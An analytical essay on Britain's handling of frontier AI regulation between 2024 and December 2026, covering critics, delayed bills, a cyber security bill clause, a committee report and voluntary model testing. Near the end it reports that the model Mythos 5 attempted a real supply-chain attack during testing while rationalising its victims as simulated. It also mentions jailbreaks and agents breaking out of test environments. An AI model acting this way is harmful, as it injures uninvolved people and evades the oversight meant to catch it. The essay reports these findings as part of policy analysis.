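In *What does the government's white paper consultation response mean for UK AI*, Thomas and Krook of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, wrote that the government's paper added detail to the existing approach for organisations developing or using AI "rather than a step-change on any key issues", although the headline of the government's press release had announced a step change. They saw a signal that Britain would probably move away from a mainly voluntary approach in the long term, but no commitment to binding rules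 in the short term. They also wanted the government to take a precautionary approach to present risks, beyond studying them to inform a future law.

### "All eyes, no hands"

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies the effects of AI and data on society, credited the government with strengthening its approach but criticised the rest of it. Michael Birtwistle, an associate director, called the approach "all eyes, no hands" in the institute's statement (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024). The government had built considerable capacity to monitor risks, through the AI Safety Institute and a central risk team, but had not given itself the powers or money to prevent them or to respond well afterwards.

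His first main argument for acting sooner was that, without a law, Britain would depend on the goodwill of companies like Microsoft, Google and Meta. He said the evidence showed that "only hard rules enshrined in law" would make developers and deployers comply, but he did not say in the statement what the evidence was. His second was that a law would probably take a year or longer to pass after it was first proposed, and that in a similar period general-purpose systems like ChatGPT had gone from a niche research area to the fastest-adopted digital product in history. If ministers waited for companies to stop cooperating, he argued, the law would come long after the problem had begun. He also warned against waiting for a scandal like the one at the Post Office, which had prosecuted hundreds of branch managers on the evidence of faulty accounting software.

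Two months earlier, Donelan had used almost the same estimate, that a bill would take about a year, to argue for testing models instead of waiting for legislation. Parliament's slowness is a reason to test models immediately, but not to delay the bill. A government can test models while it prepares a bill, and it has to start the bill sooner because it will take a long time.

Birtwistle also compared the £10 million for regulators with the "hundreds of millions" of pounds that Britain spends each year on safety in other critical industries, without naming them. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets an addition to regulators' budgets against what seems to be total spending elsewhere. Manancourt and colleagues reported that as many as 90 regulators would have to bid for the money, which would be about £111,000 each if split equally. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer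 who had criticised the white paper, dismissed the whole £100 million package as "a drop in the ocean" in PoliticsHome's *UK Could End Up "Powerless" To Prevent AI Risks*. He said regulators had "no teeth", since companies did not have to follow their guidelines, and predicted that everyone would forget the paper within about a week.

Most of that money would have helped existing regulators or researchers, so these complaints are mainly about the context-based approach. More money would not have given any regulator new authority over a company like OpenAI. To argue for new authority, critics needed Birtwistle's other argument, that voluntary commitments would not hold.

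The Ada Lovelace Institute, however, wanted legislation to cover more than the most powerful models. Birtwistle told PoliticsHome that the government was still too "narrowly focused" on the most advanced systems. The institute raised two problems that a law on frontier developers would not have solved. It complained in its own statement that no regulator would be accountable for AI in areas without a dedicated one, such as workplaces or the administration of tax and benefits. It also objected to a data protection bill then before Parliament, which it said would make it easier to automate important decisions without proper human oversight.

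### Work and copyright

Unions cared most about the workplace. Paul Nowak, general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, said AI was already helping employers decide whom to hire and fire and how to manage performance. In a statement by the TUC (2024), he accused the government of "ducking this issue" and called for employment-specific legislation. He warned that a "minimalist approach" would leave many people at risk of exploitation and discrimination.

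Nowak did not object to rules for powerful models, but he thought workers needed different rules, and sooner. The government's own example supports his case. Ms Smith, the job applicant whom a biased recruitment tool rejected, was the sort of person the TUC wanted to protect. A duty on the foreign company that made the underlying model might eventually have made such tools fairer. An employment law could have applied directly to the firm that rejected her, whichever model its software used, and would not have needed a compute threshold.

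The TUC also said the government had excluded unions from the Bletchley summit. Nowak contrasted this with America, where he said unions were at the heart of policy-making. In September 2023 the TUC had set up a taskforce of specialists in law, technology and human resources to draft an AI and employment bill. It published the bill the following spring, according to *Is the UK’s pro-innovation approach to AI regulation sustainable*, a commentary by the law firm CMS. DSIT responded to the TUC's demands by citing the Bletchley summit and the £10 million for regulators, according to The Independent's *TUC calls for AI to be regulated in the workplace*.

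The creative industries were angry about the failed talks on a voluntary copyright code. According to Pinsent Masons, the full working group of AI developers and rights holders had last met on 12 October 2023, almost four months before the government abandoned the code. The music publishers' trade body, the MPA, insisted that creators had the right to decide where and how their music was used. Its chief executive, Paul Clements, said the industry was worth more than £108 billion a year and warned against sacrificing it for "a slice of the AI pie", but welcomed ministers' promise to keep looking for a solution. Dame Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative chair of the Commons Culture, Media and Sport (CMS) Committee, said in its *AI Regulation White Paper Consultation Government Response* (2024) that "woolly words from Ministers" would give rights holders no certainty, and called for a way of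 compensating them.

Baroness Wheatcroft raised copyright with Donelan on the day of publication, after declaring an involvement with the Financial Times, which had told the committee it feared technology companies were stealing its work. Donelan did not rule out legislation but said "we cannot rush and get this wrong". Wheatcroft said she suspected many content providers would be grateful if Donelan did rush, because they were losing money all the time. "Not if we got it wrong," Donelan replied. When the chair, Baroness Stowell, suggested that Donelan thought the principles of copyright still stood, Donelan said only that the government needed a solution that worked for both sectors.

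The case for waiting was much weaker on copyright. Ministers were uncertain about what future models might do, but the copyright dispute concerned copying that had already happened, and they knew what each side wanted. Delay also favoured developers, who could carry on training while rights holders waited. Stowell made much the same complaint on 2 May, when she wrote to Donelan that the government was "avoiding taking sides on a contentious topic" and called its record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating", according to the Lords Communications Committee. Donelan had one substantial reason for caution, which was that developers could move their data mining abroad, and she wanted to discuss this with the United States. The dispute was still going on nearly two years later. In March 2026, after a consultation that drew 11,520 responses, the government said it would not introduce any reforms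 to copyright law, according to the Museums Association's *Government drops plans to introduce copyright exception for AI training* (2026).

Four days before the response paper appeared, Stowell's committee said that the government should pay more attention to AI's opportunities and to near-term security and social risks. It also warned of "real and growing" regulatory capture, meaning that the largest companies might shape the rules in their own favour, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). Harding said at the hearing that the large technology companies were the keenest on closed models, which outsiders cannot download. Donelan answered that the department consulted companies of every size, and that about a third of those represented at Bletchley had come from civil society. On 2 May the committee was still asking the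 government to make competition in AI "an explicit policy objective", according to Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs*.

### Labour's reply

Labour mostly criticised the delay. Matt Rodda, its shadow minister for AI, told PoliticsHome that ministers were "still missing a plan to introduce legislation", while the United States had issued an executive order and the EU was finalising a law. He welcomed the publication of some information at last.

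Peter Kyle, the shadow technology secretary, proposed that a Labour government turn the voluntary testing agreement made at Bletchley into a legal duty, according to Computing's *Labour party plans to force AI developers to share test data*. Companies would have to tell officials when they planned to develop systems above a certain level of capability, carry out safety tests with "independent oversight" and share the results. The proposal resembled the duty to report and give access that CLTR recommended, and was much firmer than anything in the response paper.

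On 21 February Kyle told the Commons that ministers had accepted that every jurisdiction would need "mandatory reporting of frontier AI", and that the United States and the EU had already introduced it. He asked why Donelan was "waiting for a Labour Government to keep this country safe" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions Debate*, 2024). He was slightly wrong on two points. The government had predicted "targeted mandatory interventions", which might not include reporting, and the EU did not approve its AI Act until March. But his question was fair. A minister who is sure that a law will be necessary has to explain why she isn't preparing one, and Donelan's answer about agility explained only why she had not passed one yet.

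### The Commons science committee

Greg Clark's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was less hostile than Labour and had moved closer to the government's position. In August 2023 it had called for a tightly focused AI bill that November. When the response paper came out, the committee published *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*, in which Clark welcomed the promised review of gaps in regulators' powers. His conditions for faster legislation were simpler than the government's. He told PoliticsHome that it should come faster if either companies stopped complying with regulators or a gap in regulators' powers emerged.

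The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's final report, in May 2024, agreed that Britain was right to work through existing regulators and asked the next government to "stand ready" to legislate if that approach failed. The committee asked for clearer triggers for legislation and wanted the next government to publish the review of regulators' powers as soon as possible. An election was coming, and Parliament no longer had time to close any gaps the review might find. The committee also called the £10 million for regulators "clearly insufficient". Divided equally among 14 regulators, it would have given each about 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual turnover in Britain. A company's revenue and a regulator's grant are not directly comparable, but the figure gives some idea of the legal and technical resources a regulator might face.

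The voluntary agreement on testing also worried the committee. The press had reported that some developers were not giving the AI Safety Institute access to models before release. The MPs did not know whether this was true, but said it would undermine the institute's mission if so. They asked the government to say which models the institute had tested, what it had found, and whether any developer had refused to make changes. They also asked it to name any company that had refused access and publish the company's reasons. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that DSIT did not respond when asked whether it had tested all the models it had been promised. By then the Financial Times had reported that officials were beginning to draft a law.

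Naming companies would have put some pressure on them without legislation. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, Clark presented this as a way to enforce what developers had agreed at Bletchley. It would also have given Parliament evidence, which ministers had not promised, about whether the voluntary system was working.

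### The facts in dispute

Evidence could not settle all of these arguments. A union leader who thinks hiring software is more urgent than AI-assisted cyber-attacks is partly judging whose interests should come first. But the government and many of its critics already agreed that a law would be needed for the most powerful models, and their disagreement over when to legislate was about two matters of fact. The government expected the leading companies to keep cooperating while it learned more, whereas Birtwistle and CLTR doubted that they would, at least without a legal duty behind their promises. CLTR also thought Parliament could already write rules narrow enough to bind only a few developers and still reduce the risk, but ministers were not yet confident that it could.

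## What British governments did with the proposal

By early December 2026, nearly three years after the response paper, Britain had no law imposing duties on companies for developing the most powerful AI. Parliament had almost finished considering a cyber security bill, and the Labour government had proposed adding a clause that might apply to some developers through the organisations they supply. Ministers and parliamentary committees had promised or recommended much more, but no government bill included it.

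### The 2024 drafting reports and the election

In April 2024, two months after ministers had declined to legislate, the Financial Times reported that officials were beginning to draft a law. People briefed on the plans did not expect a bill soon, but thought the law would probably limit the production of large language models. One of them expected it to make developers of the most sophisticated models share their algorithms with the government and show that they had carried out safety tests.

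The reported duties applied to the same developers as in February but were tougher, because they included testing and access to algorithms, which ministers had not listed among their examples. The conditions in paragraph 76 restricted only when the government would legislate, so the drafting did not break them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience had urged roughly this approach. In May, ministers were still telling Parliament that they would wait for a mature understanding of risk, so officials may have been preparing for a decision that nobody had yet made. Sunak then called an election for 4 July, and no draft reached Parliament.

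Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", wording very close to the response paper's "small number of developers". Sunak's government had said it would consider a law if five conditions were met, whereas Labour said it would introduce one and set no conditions. The manifesto did not say what the companies would have to do. In the same sentence, Labour promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, and that promise made more progress than the one on AI models.

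The new government weakened the commitment in its first King's Speech, on 17 July 2024. It said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it listed no AI bill for the session. With no duties and no date, the commitment was now about as vague as the Conservatives' had been, though ministers still presented a law as something they intended rather than something they might consider.

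Labour also inherited the Conservatives' promise of an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, and missed the deadline. The nearest it came was in November, when Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. He also said he would turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. He had put forward this plan in opposition. Kyle was the first British minister to name a specific duty and say when he meant to legislate for it.

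### The consultation that did not come

In January 2025 the government replied to the Commons science committee, which had asked for clear criteria for deciding whether to legislate. The government accepted that legislation was necessary, so it no longer needed the criteria. It promised to consult on binding rules and to put the institute on a statutory footing.

A statutory footing means that an Act of Parliament would set up the institute and define its job. Without one, the institute is part of a government department, and a minister can rename it, as Kyle did the following month, or close it without asking Parliament. The institute could demand a model from an unwilling company only if Parliament also granted it that power.

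The government did not open the consultation in 2025. In February the Guardian reported that ministers had meant to publish a bill before Christmas but were delaying it, partly to align themselves with President Trump's new administration. In June the Guardian reported a delay of at least a year. Kyle had decided to replace the short bill with a "comprehensive" one that would also cover copyright.

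The short bill was the closest any government came to the February 2024 proposal. It was to be a narrow bill aimed at large language models, requiring companies to give their models to the institute for testing. Adding copyright was probably a mistake if the aim was to pass something, because it tied a duty on a handful of developers to their dispute with the creative industries. Ministers had still not settled that dispute by March 2026.

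Neither of the reported reasons for delay was among the conditions that Sunak's government set in February 2024. Its condition about innovation did not mention relations with Washington, though it could be stretched to cover them. Ministers were therefore no longer applying the 2024 conditions, and they had not published new ones.

Kyle moved to another post in September 2025, and Liz Kendall replaced him. In January 2026 a speaker in the House of Lords complained that the government had "stalled" on its promise of binding rules, with the parliamentary session nearly over and no sign of a policy. Companies had to prepare for measures that might be heavy-handed while remaining "in a state of flux", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). This objection was to uncertainty about whether there would be any regulation, a problem CLTR had predicted in 2024, whereas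 business groups usually object to the cost of regulation.

### A new prime minister and no department

The session ended in the spring without an AI bill. On 20 May 2026 an MP asked Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, what the government was doing to ensure that companies developed AI responsibly. According to Westminster Brief, Narayan named the institute, a wider industry of firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use". None of these was a duty on developers. The last was the context-based approach of the 2023 white paper, without the exception that the Conservatives had made for the most capable models.

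Some Labour peers expected more. In a Lords debate on 4 June, Baroness Alexander of Cleveden said that regulation across sectors would come and that "the question is simply: when?" She compared AI to nuclear technology, which also has civilian and military uses, but noted that private companies, not government laboratories, were developing AI. She thought this and Britain's fear of impeding growth partly explained the "regulatory squeamishness", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026).

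Keir Starmer's government, which took office in 2024, worked on making pre-release testing compulsory, but the work lapsed without producing a bill. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the summer of 2026 and abolished DSIT. Narayan became AI minister at the Cabinet Office, with a seat at the cabinet table, and other AI responsibilities went to the business department and the digital and culture department. A new AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance reported directly to Burnham. On 22 July, peers used an urgent question about the abolition to press the new government on its funding and strategy for AI and science (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

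In September, the new ministers faced calls from peers for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, an "AI kill switch", according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee found that the law "does not target those who actually create and shape the systems" and that powerful developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations using their products. It said responsibility should fall on whoever was best able to prevent harm.

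Sunak's government had said nearly the same in February 2024. The Joint Committee on Human Rights was still describing the law this way two and a half years later, which is good evidence that nobody had closed the gap. But the committee was mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get a remedy. Its examples included the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for disciplinary action. Rules designed for those harms would have to cover many more companies than the few that Sunak's government had in mind.

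### The minister's speech of 12 October

Pressure to legislate for the most powerful models grew in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at the industry's conduct and reports spread of AI agents attacking government computer systems abroad. At the Labour conference, Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans and might escape their control. He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

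The second claim is weak. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) that the minister was overstating the position. A developer may train on material it owns or has a licence to use. If it copies other material without permission, it risks being sued by the owners, but it is not forbidden to train. Copyright law restricts models trained outside Britain even less. The picture agency Getty Images had to drop its training claim against Stability AI because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain.

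Narayan's argument also contradicts the government's position in February 2024, when Sunak's ministers came close to saying that existing powers could not deal with the risks. They were worried about models that British people and companies use, most of which foreign companies build. A rule that only keeps developers from training models in Britain does not address that concern.

Narayan (2026) sounded readier to act in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, delivered at Imperial College London on 12 October. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but added that the government would not "look to law alone". He did not announce a bill on frontier developers or name any duty they should have. "Wherever necessary" replaces the five conditions of 2024 with one, and it is no easier for outsiders to tell when that condition has been met.

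Narayan's main comparison was with the Industrial Revolution. He said Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them. He concluded that government needs expert institutions as well as laws, and he praised the AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff. The comparison is at least as strong an argument against his position, because in 2026 Britain had the expert institution but had not passed the law. The institute also relies on companies' permission to test their models, whereas factory inspectors could enter mills without the owners' consent.

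In the government's announcement that day, Narayan also told the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) presents this as advice. If enacted, it would be one of the strictest rules anybody had suggested, close to the pre-market permits that the Conservatives had said they were exploring.

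In a fuller written statement to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said that the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies to assess and manage the risks". Sunak had made the same point three years earlier, and both men used it to argue for government testing rather than a legal duty. Narayan's plans included using AI to find weaknesses in government software, preparing for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm, and supporting British work on ways to verify companies' claims. The only plan that could lead to new legal obligations was to consider strengthening a cyber security bill already before Parliament so that it dealt better with AI.

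### The clause in the cyber security bill

The government introduced that bill in November 2025, long before it had any plan to use it for this purpose. The bill updates 2018 regulations that protect the computer systems behind essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. The bill passed the Commons on 16 June 2026 and completed its committee stage in the Lords on 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025).

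Most of the bill concerns organisations that run or support those services. They would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Data centre operators and some digital and IT companies would also have to warn customers probably harmed by the incident (Business Quarter, *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026). Developing a powerful model would not by itself make an AI developer subject to these duties.

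On 19 October, a week after Narayan's speech, the government tabled an amendment on AI. Its stated purpose was to help the government learn how AI cyber security incidents occur and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. Ministers would therefore set the requirements for companies later, under powers that the Act gave them.

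One critic, Smith (2026), read the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article for the website UnHerd. Smith argued that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their own models and impose sanctions on those that refused. The argument relied on the bill's rules on critical suppliers, which are companies whose failure could seriously disrupt an essential service. If an energy company used an AI model, Smith wrote, the model's developer might count as a critical supplier.

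The two accounts are compatible, since ministers often take wide powers and say they intend to use them narrowly. The clause's effect on developers would depend on the secondary legislation, which the government has not yet written.

Even on Smith's reading, the clause differs from the 2024 proposal in whom it would cover. Sunak's government wanted to identify developers by how capable their models were, whereas coverage under the clause would depend on who uses a developer's model. If no essential service ran on Wren, the fictional model that turned out to be good at breaking into hospital software, its developer Fernhill might have no duties at all, however dangerous Wren was in the hands of criminals. A company with a far weaker model could be a critical supplier because a water company depended on it. The clause would still regulate by use, extended one step up the supply chain, and the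 response paper had found that approach insufficient for the most capable models.

The clause could go further than the response paper by providing for inspection and compulsory testing, backed by sanctions, which are not among the examples in paragraph 74. But these duties would have the narrower purpose of protecting essential services from cyber risks and from loss of control, where an autonomous system evades human oversight. Biological weapons, biased recruitment software and training data would presumably fall outside that purpose. The government tabled the clause without saying that any of the 2024 conditions had been met, and it no longer seemed to think it had to.

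Smith also objected that the government had introduced such a large power at the last stage for substantial amendments, leaving perhaps one day for scrutiny. Smith slightly underestimated the scrutiny, since MPs considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, but the complaint is fair. The Conservatives had consulted before suggesting duties on developers. Labour had promised a consultation of its own in January 2025, but now planned to consult industry after taking the power.

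The bill was not yet law at the start of December. Both Houses must agree on its text before it can become an Act, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' latest amendments on 7 December.

### "Guardrails for growth"

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the most detailed British plan yet for regulating frontier developers. The committee of backbench MPs, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, was made up of seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It argued that people and businesses will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that recent incidents, in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems, had damaged that trust. Donelan had also linked safety to adoption in 2024, but had concluded that Britain could wait to regulate.

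The committee found ten gaps in the British framework and made recommendations on each. The table sets them beside the closest earlier statements from Sunak's government. The committee did not make this comparison.

| Gap found in November 2026 | Nearest position in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Asked which specific risks a law should address |
| Statutory powers to get access to models | None proposed; the institute relied on cooperation |
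| Independent verification of safety claims | No duty proposed; the 2023 guide recommended outside testers |
| Controls on training, containment and use inside the company before release | Asked at what stage a pause could be necessary |
| Evidence of safety before release | Wanted thorough risk assessment, but did not say the law should require it |
| Mandatory incident reporting | Not among the examples of duties; the 2023 guide suggested it as a voluntary practice |
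| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Hoped for a consensus on whether anything would justify pausing specific systems |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Asked whether certain capabilities should trigger controls on open release |
| Liability and redress | Asked whether civil or criminal liability needed updating |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Not among the examples of duties |

In four of the ten areas, the Conservatives had only asked a question, and the committee was now telling the government to answer it. The subject was much the same as in 2024, the most capable "frontier" models, though the committee was also worried about openly released models, especially Chinese ones. The duties were far heavier, corresponding fairly closely to the strict version of the law that Fernhill would have faced.

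The committee differed most from the government's 2024 position on who makes the final decision. It pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the AI Security Institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It wanted the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide what risk is acceptable. By asking ministers to fill the gap on halting deployment, it was in effect calling for a regulator able to stop a model. In 2024 the government had not proposed a regulator for these developers, let alone one with that power.

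The MPs did not think rules for frontier developers would be enough. They described five approaches that might all be necessary: targeted legislation for known risks, a general statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The general duty would be an especially large step. The government had insisted on targeted measures in its response paper because it feared the burden of broad ones, and a regulator or court would have to decide how much prevention was enough. But the duty would not go out of date each time a new risk appeared, so it would avoid one of Donelan's main objections to legislating early.

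The committee finished its report three weeks after the government tabled the cyber clause, but still listed access to models and incident reporting as gaps. It may have been describing the law as it stood. However, the clause could only partly fill those gaps, for AI that bears on essential services. The committee's recommendations have no legal force, and by convention the government has two months to reply.

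### The business secretary's objection

On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because a country that required it might lose "access to the frontier models". *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials similarly feared that the institute might lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

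Parliament can pass whatever law it likes, so the claim about one country is wrong if taken literally. Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Reynolds presumably meant that a British law would not work alone, a more serious point. The committee had itself acknowledged that most of the firms building the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

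Reynolds was in effect requiring that other countries act too, a condition Sunak's government had never set. Burnham's government had moved towards an international answer that autumn. He had promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies and to develop a "new global code", and Byrne's committee was collecting evidence for a convention in the same year. A code might eventually remove Reynolds's objection, but nobody had drafted one, and every other government could cite the same objection as an equally good reason to wait.

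Earlier that week Blaise Metreweli, the head of the intelligence service MI6, had taken a different tone from Reynolds, calling for testing before release to become the norm. Companies could satisfy both of them by continuing to submit their models voluntarily. The February 2024 proposal had rested on the same hope. Under that proposal, an end to voluntary cooperation would have been a reason to legislate, but Reynolds feared that legislation would make companies stop cooperating.

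## Whether voluntary cooperation was enough

When Jonathan Reynolds argued against compulsory testing in December 2026, he assumed that the companies' voluntary cooperation was worth protecting. Sunak's government had treated the same cooperation as a trial in February 2024, writing that voluntary action would let it "test and learn what works". One of its conditions for introducing a law was that it had lost confidence in voluntary action.

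Voluntary cooperation began fairly well. Before the Bletchley summit, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published safety policies at Donelan's request, building on their July 2023 promises to the White House. Leading companies also pledged to give the AI Safety Institute priority access to their systems. But the government worried that competition or a growing number of developers might weaken this cooperation.

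The pledge of access was vague from the start. In June 2023, Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear what they would share. As the government described it, the Bletchley agreement on testing did not commit any named company to hand over every new model by a certain date, which left room to argue later about whether anyone had broken a promise.

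Access alone would not make cooperation effective. A company could hand over a model too late for the institute to learn much, or allow plenty of time and then ignore the results.

### Access in 2024 and 2025

When the government published its response, the institute was already testing models before their release, according to techUK's *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (2024). That spring, Politico reported that most of the leading companies were not taking part. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, summarised Politico's report in its newsletter, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models before releasing them and that only London-based Google DeepMind had done so.

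Outsiders could not check this, because companies rarely discuss unreleased models and the institute (now the AI Security Institute) had not named the ones it had tested. But the account it published shortly before the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 is consistent with much of it. The institute mentioned tests on one frontier model before release and "real engagement" from the leading companies. One model in six months was a slow start. During that time Anthropic released Claude 3, which the Center for AI Safety called the most powerful language model available to the public.

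The institute's access to models then improved. Anthropic gave it Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing the model in June 2024. The institute and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of that model and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings in November and December.

Hersey (2024) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that the institute had tested 16 models by mid-November 2024. Some were already public when the institute tested them. Officials said OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had come forward because the institute was "world leading", and that the legislation Labour had promised would make it easier to work with more companies. Two years later, officials feared that the institute would lose its access if a new regulator were created. Both views could be right, because a law might bring in reluctant companies while making willing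 ones more guarded.

### Time and depth

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. China Daily reported that they also urged the institute to work faster. Their concern about timing was reasonable, because a company cannot plan a launch around a test of unknown length. But the institute had no power to make a company wait, so slow tests were mainly a problem for the institute.

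The institute also acknowledged that month that it could not test "all released models" and would concentrate on the most advanced. Marc Warner, chief executive of the London company Faculty AI, warned that the government could face a backlog if it tried to test everything. He wanted the institute to set standards that other governments and companies could use in their own tests. Some gaps in the institute's testing record may therefore reflect a shortage of British testers rather than a company's refusal.

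An evaluation by METR gives an idea of how much a tester can do in the time a company allows. METR (2026) assessed how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could carry out AI research. Anthropic gave METR access for 10 business days, let it see the model's reasoning, supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a member of staff available for interview. METR relied mainly on this information, ran a few tests itself and called its assessment preliminary. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

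That cooperation was generous by most standards, but METR still depended heavily on what the developer told it, and two working weeks would not be long enough to check 212 sets of scores. Nothing obliged a company to give outside testers the time and depth of access that the British government had recommended in its 2023 guide.

Testing shortly before release may also be too late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, warns that risks are now emerging earlier, while companies are still developing a model. A company's own staff and AI agents may use a new model for some time before any outsider sees it. The institute also judged that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk. It proposed developing better practices with the industry and said it was not seeking to mandate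 requirements.

### What companies did with the findings

In February 2024 the government told the Financial Times that if the institute found risks, it "would expect [the companies] to take any relevant action ahead of launching", according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. People close to the companies pointed out that no law required them to change or delay a release.

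The best evidence that voluntary cooperation worked is that the companies acted on some of the institute's findings. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), citing DSIT's last annual report, says the institute identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. In September 2025, OpenAI said the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it had changed its systems to fix some of them. Anthropic said that one of the institute's "jailbreaks", a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, had led it to redesign those safeguards instead of just patching them. In April 2024, the institute had found that even basic jailbreaks worked on the public models it tested.

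A regulator might have found it harder to get these results. Testers need to know how the safeguards work to look for weaknesses efficiently, and companies may be more willing to explain this to people who cannot fine them. The institute built other relationships in the same way. Several other national institutes and independent testers use its free testing software, Inspect, and Google DeepMind has signed a new research agreement with the institute.

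However, companies had their own reasons to make most of these repairs. Fixing a safeguard costs much less than postponing a launch, and it spares the company embarrassment later. A finding that the company disputed, or could not fix before a rival released a competing model, would be a harder test of cooperation. There is no well-documented case of a company cancelling or delaying a release because of the institute's findings, and any that happened in private cannot give the public much confidence.

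The institute has at least been willing to criticise a company it depends on. In July 2026 it was testing the cyber skills of Claude Mythos 5 when the model attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that the attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

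Fear of losing access did not stop the institute from publishing these findings on 23 October, but they came too late to affect the model's release. Mythos 5 had already been available in June, when the United States temporarily stopped foreign users from accessing it, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

### The Seoul commitments and Gemini 2.5 Pro

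Companies made their most specific promises at the AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to explain the level at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

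METR's comparison of safety policies, updated during 2025, covered 12 companies, all among the 20 signatories. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so most of the companies with the most capable models had published a policy, though xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris deadline. The signatories not covered included Zhipu and the French developer Mistral. This was a good result for a voluntary agreement, but too incomplete to give the government the confidence it wanted in all relevant parties.

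Publishing a framework was also the easiest promise to check. The promise not to deploy a dangerous model was harder to check because each company set and applied its own risk thresholds. A company could keep that promise by deciding that its model fell below them.

The commitments did not promise Britain any access. Signatories would explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risks. If information was too sensitive to publish, they would share it with trusted bodies, including their "respective home governments", which for most of the leading companies meant the US government.

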